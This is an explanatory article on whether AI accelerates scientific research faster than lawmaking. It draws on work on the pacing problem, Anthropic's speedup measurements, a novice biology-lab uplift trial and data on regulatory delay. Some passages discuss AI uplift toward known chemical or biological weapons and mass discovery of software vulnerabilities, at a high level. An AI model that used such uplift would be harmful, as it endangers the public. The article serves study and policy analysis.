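# Why AI may speed up research faster than lawmaking, and whether that widens the gap between new hazards and law

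## What is the claim that AI speeds up research but not lawmaking?

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of the work of scientific and technical research, such as writing and testing computer code, looking for mathematical proofs and predicting the shapes of proteins. Research produces medicines and machines, but also dangers such as engineered pathogens and toxic chemicals, which governments limit mainly by making law. Lawmaking consists largely of people consulting, bargaining and voting, and it is unclear whether AI can make this much faster. Several writers on technology and government have therefore warned that lawmakers will fall further behind as research accelerates.

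The argument behind the warning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI speeds up research, most of all where the feedback loop is short.
2. Binding rules need human deliberation, the consent of people who disagree, and fixed schedules.
3. AI speeds up deliberation, consent and fixed schedules only a little.
4. New hazards come from research.
5. Therefore more hazards will stand without law, and for longer.

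A *hazard* here is a technology, substance or capability that could cause serious harm, and most of the hazards discussed are not AI itself. A *feedback loop* is the cycle of trying something, seeing the result and trying again. A programmer who changes a line of code learns within seconds whether the program still runs, and an AI system can repeat that loop thousands of times a day. A drug developer may wait years to see how patients respond, and faster thinking doesn't shorten that wait.

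The *governance lag* is the time from when a hazard appears to when a binding rule on it takes effect. If a company first makes a toxic solvent in 2030 and a ban takes effect in 2036, the lag is six years. But a chemist might date the hazard from the solvent's first synthesis and a regulator from its first sale, so they would report different lags.

The premises support the claim that more hazards will lack a rule better than the claim that each will lack one for longer. In a steady state, the number of hazards waiting for a rule equals the rate at which hazards appear multiplied by the average lag. If two appear each year and each waits six years, twelve are without a rule at any time. If AI raises the rate to ten a year and the lag stays the same, sixty are without a rule, but each still waits six years. The claim that hazards wait longer needs a further premise, that lawmakers can handle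 only so many at once. If they finish three rules a year while ten hazards arrive, the queue grows by seven a year and each new hazard waits longer than the last. One can also measure the wait by how much research is done during it, since six years at ten times the old speed produce as much research as sixty years did before.

### Statutes, regulations, treaties and soft law

"Law" in this argument means statutes, regulations and treaties. A *statute* is a law that a legislature passes. A *regulation* is a binding rule that an agency writes under powers given to it by a statute. Giving the agency those powers is called *delegation*, and writing the rule is called *rulemaking*. In the United States, an agency must usually publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments before making it final, a procedure called *notice and comment*. A *treaty* binds only the states that formally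 consent to it. This consent is called *ratification*, and it often requires a vote in the national legislature. Many treaties take effect, or *enter into force*, only after an agreed number of states have ratified them.

*Soft law* means guidelines, codes, standards and commitments that set expectations but that no court enforces directly. By definition, soft law does not end the governance lag, even if every company obeys it. This definition makes the conclusion somewhat easier to reach than if the question were only whether people behave safely.

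Existing law may also cover a hazard that has no rule of its own. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the general tools of the common law, the rules that judges build up case by case, already cover most of what new technology brings, and that statutes written for specific technologies tend to be brittle and to protect established firms. A court can award damages for a poison that no legislator has heard of, but only after someone has swallowed it, and waiting for harm to occur may be too late with an engineered pathogen.

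Legislatures could vote without hearings and agencies could stop inviting comments, but this would put *legitimacy* at risk, meaning the acceptance of a decision as rightly made, even by those who disagree with it. These slow steps give the losing side a chance to be heard, which is one reason it complies. In the argument, deliberation and consent are therefore requirements for binding rules, not merely delays that a better-organised government would remove.

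### From the pacing problem to asymmetric acceleration

The complaint that law falls behind technology is much older than AI. In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn coined the term "cultural lag" for the time that customs and institutions take to catch up with inventions. In 1998 Larry Downes, a business consultant with legal training, put the idea in a more memorable form as the "Law of Disruption", which holds that social, political and economic systems change incrementally but technology changes exponentially. He applied the principle to the digital economy in a book that opens with a railroad case from the late nineteenth century, in which a lawyer told the US Supreme Court that old laws could not apply to the new kind of competition that railroads had introduced. *Larry Downes, The Laws of Disruption* (Selby, 2010), a review of the book, traces the principle back to Joseph Schumpeter's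 creative destruction and Thomas Kuhn's paradigm shifts. The principle is hard to test because it provides no common unit for measuring legal and technological change.

Legal scholars were more cautious. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, wrote of the law's "race to keep up" but began by conceding that not every technology leads to litigation. An applied ethics centre at Arizona State University then funded a "Pacing Project", whose directors published *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). It addressed what they called the *pacing problem*, the claim that technology changes faster than the law and oversight meant to govern it. According to the book, computing power, DNA sequencing and internet connections had grown at enormous rates for decades, while legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower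 to react.

In one of the book's examples, the US Congress tied a set of clean-air requirements to the ozone standard then in force, although the same statute obliged the Environmental Protection Agency to revise that standard periodically. A revision would make the requirements absurd, which anyone who read the whole statute could have foreseen. This law had gone out of date, whereas the argument about AI and new hazards mostly concerns hazards that no law covers. That argument also needs evidence about the number of new hazards, which the book's growth figures don't provide. They count transistors and nanotechnology patents, which measure technical output, and some technical advances, such as a sharper brain scanner, add no hazards.

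In his introduction to the book, Andrew Askland considers who should repair outdated statutes. He recalls that Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, did not trust agencies with the job, partly because they were not responsive enough to majorities and partly because the industries they regulated could capture them. Calabresi preferred judges. Askland doubts that people wary of judicial overreach would accept judges in that role either, so the quicker repair faces the problem of legitimacy whoever carries it out.

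By 2018 the pacing problem was a familiar idea in technology policy. Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, attributes it to inventions that build on one another, citizens who quickly come to expect better tools, and governments that have grown dysfunctional. He notes that Downes saw the pacing problem as more of a benefit. Thierer connects it with a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time they see the harms, the economy depends on the technology and changing it is expensive. Faster lawmaking would not resolve this dilemma, because a quick legislature may still not know what to forbid.

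These writers were all considering technology that advances at roughly its usual pace. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask what would happen if AI multiplied that pace. They report that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. Their growth model allows for ideas becoming harder to find and for diminishing returns from adding researchers in parallel. In that model, making a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to rise about 600-fold over the decade. In their conservative scenario, it rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI systems match human researchers. They accept that slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment would hold progress back, but still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Their forecast is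 based on trends up to early 2025 and depends on AI matching human researchers.

The argument begins with an imagined history in which everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 happens in ten years. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. His brother Robert, who took part in the real deliberations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have taken a quite different and far riskier course.

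If every process in history sped up equally, however, the same events would simply happen sooner. The difficulty arises when technology alone speeds up, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call *asymmetric acceleration*. This is like slowing down everything else. In their second thought experiment, the century takes its full hundred years and brings all the technology it in fact brought, but every human being is awake for only 100 minutes a day, about a tenth of normal waking time. Each new invention would therefore get about a tenth of the human attention it actually got. People would understand less of what was happening but would still have to make decisions, and serious blunders would become more likely.

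The picture of a shortened day describes the loss of thinking time well, but it is less accurate for fixed schedules. In a century of short days, a two-week notice period is still two weeks out of a hundred years. In the accelerated decade, it is two weeks out of ten years, so ten times as much technology arrives during the notice period. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat such schedules separately and give an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. The US Food and Drug Administration held its key advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. They suggest that one possible cause was a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Even if they are right, the rule accounts for only about half of the wait. The shortened day also leaves out any help that AI might give people in using their 100 minutes. MacAskill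 and Moorhouse expect that AI advisers could help significantly, and they urge governments to adopt such tools early, but they still expect human brains and institutional calendars to limit how fast people can make good decisions.

They claim that speed creates difficulties of its own, largely because human decision-making would struggle to keep up, and that people should prepare for them now. They do not argue that accelerated progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate. Accelerated progress could also lengthen healthy lives and bring better tools for cooperation and government, so the world could be better on the whole even with more hazards that no law covers.

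The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the more modest claim that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, so the technology can change while the policy process is still under way. Its example is a rule that requires special precautions for AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers questions, and a threshold based on training may miss such improvements.

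The statement is milder because it concerns AI as the thing to regulate, makes no claim about a century of progress in a decade, and leaves open whether AI progress up to 2030 will stall, continue or accelerate. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" similar to Collingridge's: acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for proof may leave people exposed. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, explains that the report gained an interim update because one report a year was too slow. Unlike a law, an expert report can be updated without a vote in parliament.

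### What evidence would test each premise

Experimenters can test whether AI speeds up research with short feedback loops by comparing researchers who work with AI and without it, in fields where the loops differ in length. Small gains would count against the claim, as would gains that are just as large where each experiment takes a year. Such trials should count finished and checked results, because a tool may double the number of papers without producing any new substance sooner.

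The claim that binding rules need human deliberation and consent is partly factual and partly a matter of principle. Anyone can add up the waiting periods that a constitution or procedural statute requires. But measurement can't settle whether citizens ought to let an AI system bargain or vote on their behalf, because that is a question about legitimacy.

How much AI can shorten lawmaking is partly a forecast, but records of past laws provide some evidence. AI could save a good deal of time if bills spend most of their life in drafting and analysis, but little if they spend it waiting for opponents to give way. Statutes that legislatures passed within days of a disaster would show that formal procedure can be quick, and would suggest that disagreement is the more likely cause of long delays.

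Nerve agents and engineered viruses came out of research, but the argument also requires that faster research produce hazards faster, and that it do so in the fields AI accelerates. The forecast of a century's progress in a decade is an average over all fields, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy work could deliver that average even if medicine stood still. A decade with ten times as many theorems but the usual number of new poisons would fit the forecast and leave lawmakers with little extra to do. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulations to replace many physical experiments in synthetic biology and biochemistry. If they are right, research would also speed up in fields that can produce new hazards. Historians of technology could help by tracing known hazards to their origins and counting how many began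 with a discovery and how many began when somebody started making an old substance in bulk.

Researchers can also test the conclusion. They would take a reasonably complete list of hazards, date each hazard's appearance and the first binding rule on it, and see whether the lags, or the number of hazards still without a rule, had grown. They would have to decide beforehand how to treat hazards that older law already covers. They would also have to include hazards that still have no rule. A hazard that appeared in 2026 and still has no rule has a lag of unknown length, and leaving it out would make lawmakers look faster than they are.

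## Which research is AI speeding up, and by how much?

If AI helps most where feedback loops are short, its gains should shrink from the top of this table to the bottom:

| Kind of research | How researchers check a result | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and software | A proof checker or a set of automatic tests | Seconds to hours |
| Computational biology and chemistry | A simulation, or a comparison with existing measurements | Minutes to days |
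| Laboratory work | A new experiment | Days to months |
| Clinical and field trials | Outcomes in patients, crops or wildlife | Months to years |

Tests also take more resources and carry more risk further down the table. A failed software test wastes a little electricity, but a failed drug trial can waste years of work and put patients at risk. A single project may pass through several rows. A new drug, for example, can begin as a computer model, move to a laboratory and end in a hospital. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives much the same order, and puts particle physics near the slow end with drug development because particle physics experiments are so expensive.

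### Why quick checks lead to large gains

Suppose a programmer spends an hour on a change and a minute testing it. If AI cuts the hour to a minute, each round of work takes two minutes instead of 61, about thirty times faster. Suppose a biologist spends a day planning an experiment and then waits a week for cells to grow. Even if AI cuts the planning to nothing, the round shrinks only from eight days to seven. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can get. AI might still save the biologist a good deal of time by suggesting better experiments, so the project needs fewer rounds.

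Quick checks also stop mistakes from piling up. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) calculates that an AI system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. At 95% per step, it almost never will. An automatic test lets the system find the faulty step and try again. Without one, a person has to check the work at intervals, which takes more of their time on longer tasks.

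Liang builds this into a simple model of the human effort that a task needs. In the model, some share of the decisions in a task are new, meaning the AI system can't infer from its training what the person wants, so the person has to make them. Automatic checks reduce the effort of inspecting and correcting the work, but they don't remove the effort of deciding what to aim for, because a person can know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Liang presents simulations as illustrations of the model's assumptions, not as proof of them, and says that an AI system that learned during a task could overturn the model, because it might meet fewer and fewer decisions that were new to it.

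The way developers train AI systems strengthens this pattern. In one common method, a system attempts a task many times and the training process reinforces the successful attempts. A computer can check millions of programs or proofs, but nobody can run millions of clinical trials to test an AI system's proposals. AI systems can therefore get far more practice in the fields at the top of the table.

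### Speed on set tasks

Mathematics belongs at the top of the list of fields AI is speeding up, because a computer can check a formally written proof line by line, without an experiment. Software is close behind, and researchers can easily measure how long the work takes and check the results.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company gives each of its new Claude models. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and is asked to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

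These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company warns against reading them as a speedup of real training. The possible speedup depends on how inefficient the code was at the start. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all began with the same code. It shows very rapid improvement at a task with a fixed goal, a clear score and quick feedback, which is about as favourable to AI as a research task can be.

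Anthropic also tried a more open-ended project, on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. A group of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions on their own, reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. However, the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to the large models that Anthropic deploys. The score could be computed quickly, but it was an imperfect measure of what the researchers wanted to know.

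How well AI chooses what to try next is harder to grade, and the evidence is mixed. Anthropic collected 129 cases in which one of its researchers had made a choice that sent the work off course, and showed various models only what had come before that choice. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the person or the AI had proposed the better next step. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestions 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher's choice had been a strong one, it preferred the AI suggestions only about 20% of the time. AI could apparently correct some poor decisions but seldom improved on good ones, which fits Liang's view that people still have to supply some of the direction. This may change, since Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.5.

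### From lines of code to finished software

A researcher or programmer can finish many tasks faster without finishing the whole project much sooner. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain from AI carries over from one stage of software production to the next. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and combined the developers' public activity with Microsoft's data on which AI tools they used. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared what the two did afterwards.

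The three kinds of tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone until they finish a task. Developers who had adopted all three produced about 17 times as many lines of code. Their number of commits (saved bundles of related changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions that users can install) by 30%.

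Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to work that people still do at each stage, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. They summarise it with an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two must be used in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At any value below one, even an unlimited supply of AI-written code would raise final output by only a finite amount.

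The gain was smaller still when measured by how much people used the software. The number of new apps generally rose after mid-2025 in four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, though only slightly in some. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The apps may have been poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

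This was an observational study, so some of the increase may have had other causes. For example, people may adopt a coding tool just as they begin a busy project. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity over the previous twelve weeks and found no similar effects when they applied the same method to tools without AI. This makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Their data also largely miss software that companies build for internal use.

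Other measurements of AI's effect on coding vary widely. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial by Becker and others in which AI agents made experienced developers 19% slower, and studies that found gains of 35–40%. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Simone Daniotti and colleagues estimated from over 30 million GitHub commits that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised code output by only 3.6%. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* dates the 29% figure to the end of 2024, before the current coding agents were available. The 3.6% is also an estimate for output as a whole, whereas the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues compares people who adopted a tool with people who had not.

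Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its own work also get smaller as the measure gets closer to research progress. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold, and Anthropic expects that the true effect was somewhat smaller. It also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

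Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety and capability report published on 1 September, found no sustained doubling in the overall pace of progress that the company could attribute to AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, repeated the finding. This doesn't rule out a smaller speedup, such as developing models one and a half times as fast as before. The Mythos 5.1 report also mentions early signs of possible acceleration, and says that Anthropic has become less confident in its assessment because models now score near the maximum on its most concrete tests.

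Anthropic sells the models it is measuring, so it has a commercial reason to report large gains on tasks. Its safety policy also treats a dramatic acceleration of AI research as a risk threshold, which may give it a reason to estimate the overall pace conservatively. As a partial outside check, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days under an unpaid agreement. The tests were meant to help assess whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own. Ten days of tests are better evidence of how a model performs on set tasks than of how fast a company is progressing.

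### Biology on a computer and in the laboratory

Computational biology has some of the advantages of software once someone has made the measurements. With the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, Anthropic tested its models on RNA sequences, each with a score from an undisclosed experiment. The models had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Since 2018, Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The models could run their tools for up to two hours, and Dyno graded both groups by the same rules.

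On average over eight attempts, Claude Mythos 5.1's best designs scored above the 75th percentile of the human participants, and its predictions scored above the 90th. In one attempt, the model predicted the scores better than any of the 57 people. The sequences were unpublished, so it could not have memorized the answers. Anthropic tested its own product and published the result, but an outside company did the grading.

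The test compares the quality of work done in a similar length of time, and does not measure how much sooner a research programme would finish. It also leaves out the slow step of doing experiments. The model could learn from the scored sequences because people had already done the experiments that produced the scores. To find out what a newly designed molecule does in a living cell, a biologist would usually need to make it and run another experiment.

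Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps people do such experiments. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Over eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, the participants worked through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus and simplified some steps. Nobody taught the participants the methods, and they had to choose the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

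The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance would produce, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its designers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the success rate seen in the group without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

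The other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. On most tasks, people with AI got further through the procedures. In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A gain of that size would matter to someone trying to make a virus, but it is far smaller than the gains on coding tasks.

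Slow feedback and the models' mistakes help to explain the difference. When participants in the trial sent DNA samples for sequencing, the results took up to 24 hours, so even with perfect attendance they could learn from fewer than forty rounds of sequencing in eight weeks, while a program that runs in a minute can be tested forty times in an hour. The models also often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices had trouble recognising the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle a sample or what healthy cells look like.

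The trial measured how well novices learned established techniques, not how fast trained scientists make discoveries. It used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating its results as a worst-case estimate for newer systems. Experts can spot bad advice that novices follow, and software connected to laboratory equipment could take over some of the handling and run experiments overnight and in parallel. This would save researchers' time and produce more results each week, but it would not by itself make cells divide faster.

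The wait is even longer in clinical trials. Anthropic expects AI to make these trials more productive, but accepts that intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use until those decades have passed. AI could still save substantial time across a whole drug development programme by helping researchers choose better candidates, recruit patients faster and abandon failures earlier.

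### How much of this research could produce hazards outside AI?

Most of the measured gains are in software and AI development, and a faster way to train a small model does not create a new poison. But software research can uncover existing security flaws, which attackers can use only after someone has found them. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important computer systems within weeks, so many that patching them became a bigger problem for defenders than finding them.

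The RNA design test is the closest evidence for engineered pathogens and toxins. Anthropic uses it as an early warning because designing biological sequences is a step towards several kinds of weapon, including enhanced pathogens and new toxins. The company considers success at the test necessary for that kind of work but far from sufficient.

Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It doesn't think the model can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, though it is somewhat uncertain about this. Outside specialists and generalists who tested the model reported that it recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas they considered new. It also drew up overoptimistic plans, some of which ignored limits on laboratory space and staff. Anthropic concludes that these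 weaknesses matter most in open-ended research that is difficult to verify, the kind that new biological weapons require.

If that assessment is right, AI's most immediate effect on biological and chemical hazards is to let more people make things that experts already know how to make. Laws may already prohibit those things, but regulators may also have relied on few people having the skill to make them. The argument that a growing number of hazards are not covered by law depends mainly on entirely new pathogens or poisons, and the evidence that AI is speeding up their discovery is much weaker.

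## How long do laws and regulations take?

The US Department of Energy took more than six years to produce its January 2001 rule on the energy efficiency of washing machines, according to Tanglis (2016) in *Shining a Light on the “Midnight Rule” Boogeyman*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen. Tanglis counted from November 1994, when the department first asked for the public's views on new standards. It held workshops in 1996, 1997 and 1998 before proposing the rule. Tanglis was responding to Tim Walberg, a Republican congressman, who had cited the rule as an example of haste because the department issued it only three months after publishing the proposal.

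The two men agreed on the dates but not on when lawmaking begins, and any estimate of how long it takes depends on the starting point. That could be the first warning of a danger, the first draft, the formal proposal or the debate before the final vote. Governments don't routinely record when a hazard appeared, so researchers usually start from an official document. Their figures therefore leave out any years when scientists knew of a danger but officials had not yet begun to act.

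People can also disagree about when the process ends, because a law may pass in one year, enter into force in the next and impose its main duties long afterwards. Another difficulty is that an average over finished laws leaves out failed proposals.

### Bills and statutes

Most EU laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, must agree on the same text. For laws completed between 2019 and 2024, the European Parliamentary Research Service gives an average of 17 months when the two agreed at first reading and 39 months when they needed a second. According to its *Adoption of OLP acts*, 86% of these laws passed at first reading and the rest early in the second, which implies an overall average of about 20 months.

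The averages for the previous five years were almost the same, at 18 and 39 months. But the mix of laws had changed. Between 2014 and 2019, the institutions completed 28 of 401 laws without a *trilogue*, a negotiation between representatives of the Parliament, the Council and the European Commission. Between 2019 and 2024, they completed 118 of 415 that way, partly because they used an urgent procedure more often and partly because some laws only tidied up existing text. If these easy cases lowered the average, laws that needed real negotiation may have taken longer than before.

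In the United States, a bill must pass both chambers of Congress in identical form within the two-year Congress in which a member introduced it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes a process in which hardly any step has a fixed length. A committee chair decides whether the bill gets a hearing, party leaders largely decide whether the House votes on it, and ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 of the 100 members. If the two years run out, supporters must introduce the bill again. If a proposal fails in four successive Congresses and passes six months into the fifth, the time from its last introduction to passage is at most six months, although its supporters spent eight and a half years on it. Measured this way, no US statute can take more than two years, so a comparison with the EU's 39 months would be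 misleading.

Members of the US Congress introduce more than 10,000 bills in a typical Congress and enact a few hundred, although these figures exaggerate the failure rate because leaders often combine several bills into one act. In the United Kingdom, a bill normally has to pass within a parliamentary session, usually about a year, unless Parliament agrees to carry it over. Government bills usually pass, but most bills from individual members do not. In the EU, normally only the Commission can propose a law, and it drafts and consults before the formal process begins. A low failure rate may therefore mean only that weak ideas were dropped before they were formally proposed.

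### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It shows how many different durations one can give for a single law:

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal | 0 |
| December 2022 | National governments agree on their position | 20 |
| June 2023 | Parliament agrees on its position | 26 |
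| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal | 32 |
| August 2024 | The act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans on some uses of AI apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| July 2026 | An amending law postpones the high-risk duties | 63 |
| December 2027 | The first high-risk duties are due to apply | 79 |
| August 2028 | The remaining high-risk duties are due to apply | 87 |

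The Parliament and the Council settled the act at first reading, but they took more than twice the average time for laws settled at that stage. Counting from the Commission's February 2020 white paper would add 14 months to every figure in the table.

The high-risk duties cover AI in areas such as hiring and medical devices. They were the core of the original proposal and will be the last part to take effect. Most of them were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The EU thus took about eight months to agree to delay the first group of duties by 16 months and the second by a year.

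The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, took less time. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for these models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the EU institutions were still working out their positions, and negotiators then added rules that began to apply 32 months after the release. A legislature can respond to a new technology sooner if it already has a suitable bill in progress, but that depends on lucky timing. The AI Act was broader and more contested than most EU laws, so its timeline is mainly a guide to other large technology laws.

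### How a US agency makes a rule

Many statutes bind companies only after an agency has written the detailed regulations, so the time for rulemaking comes on top of the time for the statute. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, divides the work into three phases:

1. Staff identify a problem, perhaps because of a new statute or a petition from the public. They gather information and write a short paper, and managers decide whether to go ahead.
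2. Economists, lawyers and technical experts draft a proposed rule and a preamble that gives the reasons for it. Depending on the rule, they may also have to analyse its costs and benefits, its effect on small businesses and the paperwork it creates. If the rule is significant, a White House office reviews it and other agencies can object. The agency then publishes the proposal.
3. The agency reads the public's comments and either changes the rule or explains why it has not. It revises its analysis if necessary, sends a significant rule back to the White House office, and publishes the final text with the date on which it takes effect.

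Before the second phase, some agencies publish an *advance notice* to ask the public whether a rule is needed and what it might contain. The Department of Energy did this for washing machines in 1994.

Much of the work comes before the public sees a proposal. Officials told GAO that the first phase has no set length and that staff sometimes work on an issue for years before a rulemaking officially begins. For most of the 16 rules GAO examined in detail, the agency spent at least as long preparing the proposal as turning it into a final rule. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce, 2012) cites a study by Wendy Wagner and colleagues of 90 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). On average, the agency took about four years to reach the proposal and one and a half years to finish the rule, so nearly three-quarters of the time passed before the proposal.

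White House reviews take up a fairly small share of the time it takes to make a rule. Tanglis found that major rules finished between 1999 and 2015, outside presidential transitions, took an average of 2.8 years, including a total of 115 days under review, or about a ninth of the time. *A note on rule reviews at OMB*, by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, puts a typical review at roughly two and a half months, using data up to 2024. These figures may understate the effect of review, because some officials told GAO that agencies scrutinize a rule more closely beforehand if it has to go to the White House.

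Public comment takes time too. The EPA accepted comments on the Clean Power Plan, a climate rule for power stations, for just over five months. An agency then has to read and answer the comments, and it may have to redo its analysis if they lead to large changes.

### Why the estimates run from 13 months to seven years

Two of the best-known estimates come from groups with opposite politics. Public Citizen found in *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) that rules protecting the public take too long. A study in *Regulation*, a magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, concluded that the process is quick enough and that agencies face too few barriers. Both looked at *economically significant* rules, those likely to affect the economy by at least $100 million in a year. Both relied on the Unified Agenda, a list of the rules that federal agencies are working on, usually published twice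 a year.

A third estimate covers only the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Medical Xpress' *Quantifying the FDA's rulemaking delays highlights the need for transparency* (2014) reports on Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues' study of the agency's most important rules.

| Study | Rules | Start of the clock | Time to the final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 16 rules from four agencies, 2006–2008 | The agency's best estimate of when it began | Mean of just over 4 years; range of about 1 to 14 |
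| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules, from more than 20 years of data | Unified Agenda records | Mean of 2.4 years |
| Tanglis | Economically significant rules, 1999–2015, outside presidential transitions | Three months before the first listing in the Unified Agenda | Mean of 2.8 years |
| Cato Institute | 361 economically significant rules, 2005–2014 | First listing in the Unified Agenda | Median of 401 days |
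| Medical Xpress, on Kesselheim and colleagues | The FDA's most important rules, 2000–2012 | Includes a phase before the proposal | Median of 7.3 years |

The choice of agencies explains much of the spread in these estimates. In GAO's sample, four rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, took just over a year on average. Those from the Department of Transportation took just over three years, the EPA's five and a half, and the FDA's seven, which is close to Kesselheim's figure. GAO chose four rules from each agency, so the slower agencies strongly influenced its average. It warns that the sample does not represent all agencies or all rules. The Cato sample included many more agencies. The median rule from one of them, the office that runs the public health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid, took just over a year.

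The start date matters less when both studies use the Unified Agenda. *On Midnight Regulation* (2016), from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, criticised Tanglis for counting from three months before a rule's first listing. It also objected that he assumed the lists came out every April and October, when some had appeared in July or December, and that he left out rules with a duration of zero or less. The Cato study kept 22 of these rules, which agencies had finished before or as they listed them. Without them, its median rises from 401 to 440 days, and counting from three months earlier would bring it to about a year and a half, still far below Tanglis's 2.8 years.

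Most of the remaining difference probably comes from comparing a median with a mean. In the Cato sample, 46% of the rules took less than a year, but 11% took more than five years. Those long cases raise the mean substantially but hardly affect the median. The median is the better guide to how long a typical major rule takes, but the long cases may matter more to someone worried about dangerous substances, because many of them come from agencies that deal with physical hazards.

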